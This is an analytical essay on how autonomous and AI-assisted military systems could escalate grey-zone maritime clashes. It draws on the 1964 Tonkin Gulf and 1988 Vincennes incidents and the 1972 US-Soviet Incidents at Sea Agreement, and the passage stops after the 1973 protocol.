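# Machine-speed incidents in grey-zone confrontations and how to keep them from escalating

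## Grey-zone confrontations and what machine speed changes

A grey-zone confrontation is a contest in which a state uses coercion to change who controls a place while staying below the level that would provoke an armed response. At sea it mostly looks like policing. Coast guard ships circle a reef, fishing boats anchor beside it for weeks, one crew turns a water cannon on another, and both governments release video. The best-known arenas are the South China Sea and the waters around Taiwan. The states involved are now adding uncrewed ships, submersibles and aircraft, automated surveillance, and software that recommends targets. Some of this equipment can work at machine speed, meaning that software sets the pace of sensing and response and a person cannot review each step. The worry is that a clash that officers and diplomats would once have contained could grow into a war before they had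 time to assess it.

The term "grey zone" is loose. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) concedes that its meaning "remains vague", and Gapany, in *Moving Beyond the Grey Zone*, objects that writers mostly use it for any Chinese assertiveness short of open conflict. The objection is fair, because people apply the term to export controls, fake social media accounts and rammed fishing boats, and only the last bears directly on whether ships start shooting.

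### Who takes part, and why over islands

States usually put coast guards in front and keep their navies in the background, because a coast guard can block or board a foreign vessel and describe the act as law enforcement. The Strategist's *China’s grey-zone fleet is eroding Taiwan’s control at sea* (2026) lists other vessels used alongside them around Taiwan: militia fishing boats, sand dredgers, logistics ships and cargo vessels with opaque ownership. *China’s maritime hybrid warfare* (2026), from Hybrid CoE, a European centre that studies hybrid threats, describes the mix of military, paramilitary and "pseudo-civilian" vessels as a way to exploit gaps in the law.

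The maritime militia is the least familiar of these forces. China defines it as "an armed mass organization composed of civilians retaining their regular jobs". Some of its boats are purpose-built, with hulls strengthened for ramming, and others are working trawlers. In *All Together Now*, the Asia Maritime Transparency Initiative (AMTI), a ship-tracking project in Washington, reported a daily average of 241 militia vessels at twelve reefs in 2025, the highest figure for any year. AMTI had to count them from satellite images because most of these boats do not show up reliably on the transponder system that merchant ships use.

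Joseph Potter's *Beyond Swarming* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) draws on open sources to identify 270 incidents between 2012 and 2025 in which Chinese militia boats harassed, assaulted or otherwise interfered with others. In 48% of them, the militia operated together with the China Coast Guard. The total is approximate, because reports fell under a Philippine president who wanted good relations with Beijing and rose under a successor who preferred publicity. None of the incidents started a war. In 2014, about 190 Chinese and Vietnamese vessels jostled almost daily for nearly three months over an oil rig, and the confrontation ended when the Chinese ships left.

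The opportunities for such an incident are increasing, though. China and the Philippines both claim Scarborough Shoal, where AMTI's *Occupational Risk* (2026) counts 933 China Coast Guard ship-days (one ship present for one day) in the first half of 2026. The total was 1,099 for all of 2025 and 516 for 2024. Chinese and Philippine government ships encountered each other there on 112 of the 181 days in the first half of 2026.

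In *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, Altman (2020) assembled new data on attempts at conquest and found that their form has changed. Before 1945, states often started a war and then occupied a large territory, but now they more often seize a small piece and then try to avoid war. Uninhabited shoals suit this approach because taking a place with few inhabitants and no garrison is less likely to provoke a fight, although Altman still considers each seizure a gamble.

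The usual explanation is resources, which Potter lists for the South China Sea: 190 trillion cubic feet of gas, 17 billion barrels of oil, fish, and trade routes. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) doubt that material value explains much about seizures of small territories since 1945. They argue that states more often take territory to be seen taking it, and that the impulse often comes from officers seeking to advance their careers. If they are right, cheap drones deserve some separate attention because they give ambitious commanders more ways to be noticed.

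Patrolling also has a legal use. In early June 2026, a Chinese coast guard cutter and a survey ship closed in on the Pratas Islands, a lightly defended outpost of Taiwan more than 400 km from its main island. The cutter announced by radio that it was enforcing the law there, and the stand-off lasted about 34 hours. Sari Arho Havrén points out in RUSI's *China’s Grey-Zone and Geoeconomic Coercion Below the Threshold of Conflict* that each such visit leaves a record of patrols and broadcasts that Beijing can later cite as proof of jurisdiction. An uncrewed boat can also add to that record, and can stay out longer than a crewed one.

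### Three ways a clash can grow

RAND's *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a line at least one participant considers significant. Each side draws its own lines, so a state can cross another's line without knowing it exists. The study distinguishes three mechanisms of escalation, which need different remedies. The shoal examples are invented.

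| Escalation | What happens | At a shoal | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | A state chooses to escalate | A government orders its coast guard to ram supply boats until the rival stops sending them | Deterrence |
| Inadvertent | A state chooses an act without foreseeing its effect on the rival | A navy sends a drone low over an outpost to take photographs, and the garrison expects a bomb | Making each side's lines known |
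| Accidental | The trouble follows from an act nobody chose | A steering fault drives a patrol drone into a fishing boat and kills two men | Training, clear orders, control over one's own forces |

Real cases are bigger but have the same structure. The American-led advance into North Korea in 1950 brought China into the war, which Washington had thought unlikely. Beijing had tried to warn Washington, but too subtly. In August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake and Britain raided Berlin the next night, which contributed to the German decision to bomb British cities for months. Threats would not have helped in either case, because a threat works on a government that is weighing whether to escalate, and here nobody realised there was anything to weigh. RAND also objects to the familiar image of an escalation ladder, because nobody climbs a ladder by accident. It prefers the image of a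 climber on a steep ravine face, with the worst outcomes at the bottom.

Incidents involving automation are hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose an armed drone fires on a boat because its program classed the boat as hostile. The program ran as written, so there was no malfunction that better maintenance could have prevented. A commander chose to send the drone, but no person chose to fire that shot. Under the table's definitions, the shot is accidental escalation, but the decision behind it resembles inadvertent escalation because someone deployed the system without foreseeing what it would do when facing a rival.

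### Watching, advising and firing

Public argument about "military AI" tends to run together three different things, and a person decides at a different point in each.

Automated surveillance software combines satellite images, sonar and transponder signals to find and track vessels and flag unusual behaviour, such as a trawler that is not fishing. The Strategist's *AI is changing Indo-Pacific naval operations* (2025) reports that China's navy and coast guard use AI to automate surveillance across disputed waters, and that the United States, Australia, Japan, South Korea and India have their own programmes. A person still makes every decision that follows, including whether to send a ship, but the software influences those decisions by selecting what appears on the screen.

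AI advice goes a step further by recommending what to do about a contact or which target to strike first. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military already uses in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that opens the way to more use of AI in choosing targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting. A person then accepts or rejects the AI's recommendation. The value of this human check depends on how much time the person has and how strong their automation bias is, meaning their tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence.

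An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further action by a person. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) sets out the gradations in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons:

- With a human *in* the loop, an operator picks the target or group of targets and the weapon attacks only those. Some guided missiles work this way after launch.
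- With a human *on* the loop, the weapon picks its targets while an operator watches and can halt the attack.
- With a human *out of* the loop, the last human decision is to switch the weapon on, in a chosen place and for a chosen period.

American policy bans none of these. The directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person can exercise that judgment by deciding how and where to use the weapon, without approving each shot. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, which include many of the drones that encounter each other over disputed reefs.

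The definition of an autonomous weapon is also shifting. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets should itself count as a weapon system, whatever delivers the explosive. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The practical problem is probably worse than the disagreement over definitions. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint US-Chinese publication that opens with Sisson, the Chinese contributor Sun Chenghao writes that in many systems with a human nominally in or on the loop, the role has shrunk to formal approval with little real chance to intervene. An officer with four seconds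 to press "confirm", for example, is formally in the loop but has little time to intervene. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised a similar concern at a Washington hearing in September 2026.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

Whether anyone has more than four seconds depends on which of three clocks is running.

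Sensors and weapons operate in seconds. In the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen fired ballistic missiles at shipping, the destroyer USS Carney had "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" to deal with one from start to finish, its captain told reporters, according to Navy Times' *Inside the USS Carney's harrowing and unprecedented deployment*. In that time the crew had to establish, among other things, whether the missile was inbound at all, as Task & Purpose recounts. Against a slower threat, a captain has minutes. Governments need hours to find out what happened, reach a minister and perhaps call the other side, and sometimes hours are not enough. In October 2016 the destroyer USS Mason launched interceptors at a "possible inbound missile" off Yemen. Three days later the US Navy still could not confirm that there had been a missile, and officials thought it may have been a false alarm,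 according to Military Times' *False alarm may have triggered U.S. Navy warship's missile defense system* (2016). A ship that fired on a false alarm beside a contested reef would have other countries' vessels all around it.

For the middle clock, imagine a patrol ship lying stopped near a shoal when an unknown sea drone heads straight for it at 35 knots, about 18 metres a second. The time left is the distance divided by the closing speed. From 5 nautical miles the drone arrives in 5/35 of an hour, or about 514 seconds. From 2 nautical miles it takes about 206 seconds, a little under three and a half minutes. The captain cannot spend all of that. If the drone may carry explosives and the captain wants to stop it at least half a nautical mile away, the last 51 seconds are already gone and 206 becomes 154. In that time the captain has to:

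- confirm that the contact is a real object and not sea clutter
- work out whether it will hit the ship or pass it
- judge whose it is, whether anyone is aboard, and whether it carries a warhead or a camera
- warn it by radio, light and siren, knowing that a craft with no crew may be unable to answer
- get the ship moving and see whether the drone follows
- check what the rules of engagement (a state's orders on when its forces may warn, disable or fire) allow against an uncrewed craft that has not attacked
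- report to headquarters
- decide whether to hold fire, disable the drone or destroy it, early enough for the gunners to act.

A ship already making 20 knots can gain time by turning directly away. This cuts the closing speed to 15 knots, so the drone needs 480 seconds to close the same 2 miles. Turning also helps the crew judge the drone's intent, because a drone that was only passing will not change course to follow. A ship stopped beside a reef benefits much less.

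So this drone does not force anyone to respond at machine speed. Three minutes is short, but a trained crew can do a fair amount in that time. The crew cannot consult its government, though, and a hotline between capitals is too slow to help. The decision rests with the captain and with whoever wrote the captain's orders months before. The case for handing the job to software gets stronger as the number of drones rises. Four drones approaching from four directions at 2 miles leave about 51 seconds for each if the crew deals with them one at a time. The case also gets stronger if heavy swell keeps the ship from detecting a low hull until it is half a mile away.

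### What automation does to the risk

The best-known danger is that people have less time to make decisions. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes how competition could push militaries to remove people from decisions, even if they would rather keep them, because they fear a rival's faster system will act first. In the extreme case, a "flash war", opposing systems trigger each other before anyone can intervene.

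Misidentification may matter more in the grey zone. Machine learning needs many examples and performs poorly in situations unlike its training data, and a crisis at a reef is rare and unfamiliar. Even people struggle to classify the boats there, since a militia trawler may ram a patrol boat in the morning and look like any other fishing vessel by noon. Broad orders are also a problem. A human officer can interpret an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", and can even ignore it when events have overtaken it. The 2021 CNAS paper, which gives that example, argued that no AI system could follow guidance that broad. Language models have since made that claim much weaker for AI in general, but it still applies to a drone running fixed rules. Even a system that can interpret an instruction may not apply it well while a rival tries to confuse its sensors.

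Autonomy also makes intent harder to judge. When a crewed ship opens fire, the other side can usually assume that the captain meant to, though it may wonder whether the captain's superiors approved. If the ship is autonomous, the victim has to consider whether the cause was an order, a programming mistake, a fault or interference by a third party, and the owner's explanation will sound the same whether or not it is true. The owner may also be unable to stop the craft. Autonomy appeals to navies partly because a craft can keep operating after it loses its connection with the operator (a "lost link"), but it then cannot receive an order to return.

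Finally, drones make provocation easier because they carry no crew. A government may send one where it would hesitate to send twenty sailors, and the rival may shoot it down for the same reason.

That last point is also the main counterargument. With no crew aboard, a collision or a shot destroys equipment rather than killing people, so a government has less public anger to satisfy. For the same reason, a drone makes a poor tripwire, a small force placed so that an attack on it would draw in a stronger defender. Whether the lower stakes outweigh the larger number of incidents depends on how governments treat the loss of a drone, which cannot be determined from theory.

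Better evidence is a clearer benefit of automation. CNAS concedes that AI used for intelligence could make military strength easier to judge and so defuse some conflicts early. Cameras and trackers that run all day also make it harder to lie about who rammed whom. Havrén wants states to record and publish every incursion, arguing that a patrol adds far less to Beijing's claim once others have publicly documented it. In a crisis, however, a government that has released the video will find it harder to let the matter drop.

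Machines also do not get tired or frightened, and some shots at sea are fired by people who are both. But fear can also make people hold back. CNAS notes that AI pilots in simulated dogfights used different tactics from human pilots because they could accept more risk to themselves. An autonomous patrol boat would be useful on a long night watch, but its lack of fear would be a liability when two vessels are heading for each other and one has to give way.

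### No documented case so far

CNAS, Sisson and the Congressional Research Service all discuss the danger of an autonomous weapon causing a grey-zone incident, but none of them gives an example of this happening. By 2021 drones had been involved in escalatory incidents in the East China Sea, the South China Sea, Syria and the Strait of Hormuz. CNAS attributed none of these to autonomy, which it treated as a future complication. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

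The clean record of these weapons is only mildly reassuring, because few states have fielded them. Sun thinks the probability of an AI-driven military crisis cannot be calculated, because there is too little data on how military AI fails in real use. An incident could also go unnoticed. Colin Kahl, an American contributor to the same publication, observes that outsiders can hardly tell a drone that runs AI software from one that does not. A navy whose software had fired on a rival's boat would also have good reason to blame the operator.

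## Sensors misread in the Tonkin Gulf in 1964 and the Persian Gulf in 1988

No one has documented an autonomous weapon causing a clash at sea, so the closest evidence comes from crews who misread their instruments under pressure. Two American cases have unusually full records. In August 1964, two destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, off North Vietnam, fired for about two hours at boats that were not there, and American aircraft bombed North Vietnam the next day. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that its radar had tracked correctly from take-off.

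### A real attack on 2 August 1964

The destroyer USS Maddox had gone to the Gulf of Tonkin with a van full of intercept equipment and orders to locate North Vietnam's coastal radars. South Vietnamese commandos were meanwhile raiding the same coast in fast boats, with American planning and training. Different offices ran the two programmes, and officials in Washington thought of them as separate. They looked connected from the shore, because commandos had shelled the island of Hon Me on the night of 30 July and the Maddox was steaming nearby two days later.

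According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Truth About Tonkin* (2008), there is no doubt that three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the Maddox on the afternoon of 2 August. Intercepted messages had warned the Americans, and the Maddox fired first, with three warning shots. Afterwards it had one bullet hole, while the boats were damaged and at least four of their sailors died. Hanoi may not have wanted the fight. Naval headquarters in Haiphong had written an order not to attack by day, but its radio operators took two hours to send it, and a newer message directing the boats towards the enemy followed within minutes. American analysts also read these messages. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, thought a local commander might have miscalculated or acted on impulse, and President Lyndon Johnson sent a protest note but did not order bombing.

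Johnson sent the Maddox back with a second destroyer, the Turner Joy, and the State Department warned Hanoi of "grave consequences" if it attacked again. Captain John Herrick, who commanded both ships from the Maddox, expected another attack. He wrote in a message included in the Navy Department Library's *Formerly Classified Documents from 2 August* that North Vietnam "now considers itself at war with us" and would attack American ships on sight.

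### The night of 4 August

At 18:15 local time on 4 August, an American listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, warned the destroyers of a possible operation against them that night. Shortly after 20:00 the ships' radars picked up contacts some 40 miles away, which later faded. At 21:08 another contact appeared at 15 miles. Navy pilots flew to the spot and saw the destroyers' wakes clearly, but no boats.

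At 21:34 a contact less than 5 nautical miles from the Maddox seemed to be closing at nearly 40 knots. Three minutes later, at 6,200 yards, it seemed to turn away, and officers in the ship's control room took the turn as a sign that it had launched a torpedo. A torpedo fired from that range would have had almost no chance of hitting, and North Vietnamese crews were supposed to fire from within 1,000 yards. Both ships began evasive turns anyway, and at 21:40 Herrick reported that he had opened fire.

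Each time a destroyer turned hard, its rudders reflected the noise of its own propellers. The sonar operators mistook the noise for another torpedo, and the ship turned again. The crews counted more than two dozen of these supposed torpedoes. Radar contacts also appeared on all sides, lasted a few sweeps and vanished, and the Turner Joy fired more than 300 rounds at them. The man directing the Maddox's main guns thought he was aiming at high swells.

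The shooting stopped at 23:35, with a claim of two boats sunk. Within an hour Herrick had become unsure what had happened. He signalled, "Entire action leaves many doubts except for apparent attempted ambush at beginning," and suggested an air search for wreckage in the morning. Washington launched air strikes at 10:30, eleven hours after the last shot, without waiting for a search. Johnson announced the bombing before some of the pilots had reached their targets (Los Angeles Times, 1985). On 7 August Congress passed the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, with two senators against. It gave Johnson the authority he wanted for a war that, at its height, kept more than half a million American troops in the region.

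### The intercepts

In Washington, signals intelligence overcame Herrick's doubts. The fullest account of that intelligence is *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, a once-classified study by Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence for the United States. The study, which the agency released in 2005, drew on 122 relevant intelligence products, while the official version had used 15. Hanyok concluded that nobody attacked the destroyers that night. The North Vietnamese navy was salvaging two of the boats damaged on 2 August.

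The 18:15 warning rested on a fragment of a message telling North Vietnamese boats to prepare for "military operations". The fragment named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase can also mean a long journey. An American station in the Philippines read the same message as being about refuelling, but gave it a low priority, so its version came out about two hours after the shooting had ended. Phu Bai's analysts worked out that one of the boats in the message was damaged and needed a tow, but they reported this at 21:40, just as Herrick was opening fire.

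The other message, which looked like a North Vietnamese report on the battle, was actually two separate messages that NSA analysts had joined into one translation. The Philippine station wrote that "two comrades" had been sacrificed, while the NSA wrote "two ships". The first of the two messages was timed only an hour after the destroyers opened fire. Drafting, encrypting and relaying it would have taken time, so someone had probably composed it before there was any battle to report. Two of the five pieces of evidence that McNamara and the military chiefs listed for an attack came from this translation.

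Hanyok found that nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts never reached the NSA's summaries. He attributed this to people trying to support the Navy's claim, and did not think they had conspired or invented anything. Louis Giles, the NSA's policy director, replied in the agency's *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005). He accepted that Hanyok had strengthened the case against a second attack, but disputed some of his other statements. They disagreed mostly about how the analysts behaved.

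The human witnesses were no more reliable than the sonar. The Navy Department Library's *Formerly Classified Documents Subsequent to 4 August 1964* reproduces statements the crews wrote on 7 August. Men on the Turner Joy described torpedo boats, a searchlight and a torpedo's wake. Their captain offered many more statements about machine-gun fire, but warned that these were "so varied as to be confusing rather than helpful". Herrick now wrote that a torpedo-boat action had "certainly" taken place. According to HistoryNet, McNamara still thought the attack probable in 1995 and did not abandon that view until 1999.

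### Seven minutes in the Strait of Hormuz

In 1988 the US Navy was escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf during the war between Iran and Iraq. An Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark the year before, and under new rules of engagement captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield also used by airliners, and American intelligence had warned of an attack over the 4 July weekend. The cruiser USS Vincennes had one of the most advanced combat systems afloat, Aegis, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many aircraft and ships at once.

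On the morning of 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired on the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate pursued them and opened fire at 10:13 local time. The Vincennes was by then in Iranian territorial waters, according to ADST's *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (2014), although its crew said in radio warnings to the approaching aircraft that the ship was in international waters. Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai four minutes after the ships opened fire. It was 27 minutes late, and its route passed over the fighting.

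Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed what happened next from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The table is based on his report, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Distances are in nautical miles.

| Local time | What Aegis recorded | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | Aircraft at 47 miles, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
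| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor looks at the airline schedule |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | The ship sends its first radio warning |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports a military code, and the word "F-14" spreads; a gun jams |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The ship tells its commander it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns; an officer calls out that it may be an airliner |
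| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Captain Will Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and speeding up |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The ship launches two missiles |

The missiles hit at 13,500 feet and killed all 290 people aboard. The airliner had climbed steadily since take-off.

The mistaken "F-14" identification came from a console that was awkward to use. Aircraft answer a ship's electronic query with a code, and one type, Mode II, belongs to military aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas. The zone from which the console picked up replies did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand, and he left it over the airfield for almost 90 seconds. He then got a Mode II reply, which Fogarty thought could have come from a military aircraft on the ground,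 carried unusually far by atmospheric conditions. The main Aegis record held only the airliner's civilian code, but an operator had typed "F-14" beside the track on the big screen, and the crew was ready to believe it. American ships in the area had issued 150 challenges in the month before, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners.

The altitude error is harder to explain. The big screens could not show altitude in real time, so the crew had to watch a number on a small display to tell whether an aircraft was climbing. The petty officer who kept reporting a descent had that display in front of him, and the number was going up. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he expects. Fogarty also considered a simpler possibility, that the petty officer read out the range, which was falling,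 and others took it for altitude. Several of the crew remembered seeing 7,800 feet around the time of firing, but the tapes show that figure 33 seconds after the missiles struck, when the airliner was falling into the sea.

Rogers had known about the aircraft for about three minutes and 40 seconds, and spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He relied on his senior air-warfare officer, who passed on the reports of a descent without looking at his own display. The officer told the inquiry that the data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

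Opinions differ on whether this changed the outcome. Fogarty thought that a captain who had relied only on the Aegis data might not have fired. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that an unidentified aircraft was heading for the ship and ignoring warnings, so Rogers had to treat it as hostile whether it was climbing or not.

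The experience of the frigate USS Sides, 18 miles away, is some evidence against Crowe's view. Its captain judged the same aircraft harmless, partly because it was sending out no radar signals and because F-14s were poor weapons against ships. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a pilgrim flight. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the Sides was not in a gunfight and the aircraft was not heading for it.

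### Trusting machines and ignoring them

Automation bias can lead an operator to act on a machine's wrong answer, or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Operators can also make the opposite mistake and disregard a machine that is right. They often learn to do this after too many false alarms, but they can also do it because a trusted colleague is shouting.

The Vincennes crew made two errors in the same room within four minutes. The main one was disregarding a correct machine. The key officers never looked at Aegis's altitude reading, which is not quite distrust, because nobody on board decided the reading was wrong. The false F-14 identification was closer to automation bias, since an operator accepted a reading from one device while the main system held only a civilian code.

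The Tonkin crews had little automation. Their radars and sonars produced blips and noises, which people interpreted as boats and torpedoes. But their behavior resembled automation bias, because they kept firing on instrument readings while pilots overhead reported seeing no enemy boats. Officials in Washington then similarly trusted the intercepts, which seemed more objective than a tired captain's doubts.

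The clearest cases of automation bias came during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. They involved the American Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles and relies on software for much of the work of classifying targets. On 23 March a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the battery received no valid identification signal from it. The crew had about a minute to decide and accepted the classification. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later criticised the system's degree of automation and the extent to which the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited a mass missile attack, but nearly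 everything in the sky over Iraq was friendly.

### Why only Tonkin led to a wider war

Neither the size of the error nor the quality of the first reports can explain what followed each incident. The Vincennes killed 290 people, while the second Tonkin attack killed nobody. In July 1988 the American government had an account at least as convincing as the one in 1964. Crowe told reporters that the aircraft had been outside its normal air corridor, flying at more than 500 miles an hour and diving. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared these claims with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all of them.

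One difference is that the stronger state felt attacked in 1964 and the weaker one in 1988. In 1964 the United States had carriers in range and could strike within hours. Iran in 1988 was exhausted by eight years of war and had lost warships that April in a one-day fight with the US Navy. It accepted a UN ceasefire resolution on 18 July, two weeks after the shootdown, and took its complaint to the International Court of Justice. The United States had no attack to avenge and wanted the war to end. In its statement on the inquiry, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the White House blamed the accident on the conflict between Iran and Iraq and said it hoped for a settlement.

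Johnson's government, by contrast, already had plans to escalate. By June 1964 American planners had listed 98 targets in North Vietnam, and officials had drafted a resolution for Congress. After the real attack on 2 August, the government sent a protest note, but the embassy in Saigon complained that merely continuing to patrol would look as if the United States "flinches from direct confrontation". Johnson, who was running for election against Barry Goldwater, a noted hawk, also publicly promised to destroy any force that attacked again. That promise probably mattered a good deal when he responded with air strikes to an imaginary attack two days after the real one.

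The error seems to have been more than a pretext. Hanyok finds it hard to imagine the strikes going ahead without the intercepts, and Congress would surely have been slower to pass Johnson's resolution if no attack had been reported that night. Most likely, political readiness made a wider war probable, and the false report of an attack determined when it began. In the terms used earlier, the air strikes were deliberate escalation, but they answered an attack that had not happened. A false report of an attack near a disputed reef would be more dangerous than the Vincennes case if the side that believed it also had a plan for retaliation and had publicly promised to respond.

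### Would more automation have helped?

When parts of Fogarty's findings leaked, Pentagon sources blamed the crew of the Vincennes and cleared Aegis, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. Blaming the crew makes more automation look like the obvious remedy, and a little more would probably have fixed the altitude error. Fogarty and Crowe both wanted the big screens to show altitude information. A screen that marked the aircraft as climbing would have shown everyone that the man calling out a descent was wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, said the Navy would modify its displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

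An Aegis system that fired by itself would have needed rules from the same officers, because it could not distinguish an airliner from a fighter. Those officers had already labelled the aircraft "assumed enemy" as it left the Iranian coast, and had told their commander that they would fire at 20 miles unless it turned away. When it reached 20 miles, Rogers waited because he had no sign of a fighter's radar. Software applying the announced rule would have fired then, about a minute and a half before he did. A rule against shooting at climbing aircraft would have saved the passengers, but Crowe noted that an attacker could still have struck from that height.

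In the Gulf of Tonkin, modern tracking software might well have rejected most of the radar contacts, since real boats do not vanish after a few sweeps, and a better sonar could have recognised the ship's own rudders. The crews might then have stopped firing within minutes. The decision in Washington would have been harder to change. A program that compared the night's intercepts with those of 2 August would have shown that the orders and position reports of a real attack were missing, but Phu Bai's analysts had already reported that the suspect boats were under tow, and nobody acted on that report. Johnson approved the air strikes at least half an hour before the NSA issued the translation that was supposed to prove the attack.

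## The 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and its successors

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union reached the Agreement on the Prevention of Incidents On and Over the High Seas (INCSEA), which set rules for how their ships and aircraft should behave around each other. The United States had no such agreement with North Vietnam or Iran, both much less dangerous rivals at sea. INCSEA is still the model most people turn to when they want rules for the South China Sea or the Taiwan Strait.

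### Collisions and close passes

In the 1950s most of the deaths were in the air. American aircraft flew along Soviet borders, and sometimes across them, to find radars, and Soviet fighters shot some of the planes down. McKinney (2019), reviewing naval historian David Winkler's *Incidents at Sea*, puts the toll at more than a hundred airmen. Satellites took over much of this work after 1960, but by then the Soviet Union was building an ocean-going navy. Its unarmed spy trawlers were the first to push in close to American carriers, and its warships followed.

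*Application of INCSEA Principles to the Taiwan Strait* (Chai, 2003) describes several kinds of encounter. Ships cut across the paths of carriers that were launching aircraft and of ships that were refuelling and could not easily turn. Aircraft flew low over decks. Crews aimed guns, missile launchers and fire-control radars at each other, and shone searchlights at each other's bridges. In May 1967 the destroyer USS Walker was manoeuvring in the Sea of Japan, trying to keep Soviet warships away from an American carrier's flight operations, when it collided with one Soviet destroyer on 10 May and another the next day. A year later a Soviet bomber made a low pass over the carrier USS Essex, turned for another run, flew too low and crashed into the sea, killing its entire crew.

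Washington had proposed talks a few weeks before the bomber crashed, but Moscow did not accept until November 1970. In *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, Redden and Saunders (2012) give three reasons why Moscow agreed: fear that an incident would escalate, the growing similarity between the two sides' spying, and détente. They think the fear of escalation probably mattered most, though they admit that the evidence doesn't allow a precise weighting. Encounters in the air involved a few aircraft in known places under the orders of ground controllers, whereas a collision at sea could draw in other warships nearby. In 1970 the Soviet Navy had put more than 200 vessels to sea in a single exercise. A Soviet interpreter said privately that naval leaders worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill to work near American ships far from home.

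By then both navies also stood to lose from harassment. Soviet spy ships and long-range aircraft were operating off American coasts, where they were as exposed to it as American ones were off Soviet coasts. The Soviet Union also had a large merchant fleet with no escort.

### The text

The naval staffs needed only two sessions of nine days each, according to Smith, in *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. John Warner, the US Navy Secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the result in Moscow on 25 May 1972, during President Nixon's summit there. It has ten short articles. Raynova (2016), in *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area*, collects the main terms, which in plain words are these:

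- **Articles I and II** define the ships and aircraft covered, all of them crewed, and tell captains to obey the ordinary international rules for preventing collisions.
- **Article III** deals with ships. They must stay well clear of each other, keep from disrupting the other side's formations, and not hinder ships that are launching aircraft or taking on fuel. A ship that is spying on another must keep far enough away to avoid any risk of collision. Crews must use recognised signals to show what they are doing. They must not simulate attacks by aiming weapons, launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges.
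- **Article IV** tells aircraft commanders to use "the greatest caution and prudence" in approaching. It bans simulated attacks, aerobatics over ships and dropping dangerous objects near them.
- **Article V** requires a signal before a ship launches or lands aircraft, and navigation lights on aircraft flying in the dark.
- **Article VI** requires radio notice, normally three to five days ahead, of anything that will endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile test.
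- **Article VII** has the two navies exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés in Washington and Moscow.
- **Article VIII** sets the agreement's term and lets it renew itself.
- **Article IX** requires a meeting each year to review how the agreement is working.
- **Article X** set up a committee to consider, among other things, whether fixed minimum distances would be practical.

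That committee's first meeting produced the protocol of May 1973. According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary of the protocol, each side pledged not to make simulated attacks on the other's non-military ships.

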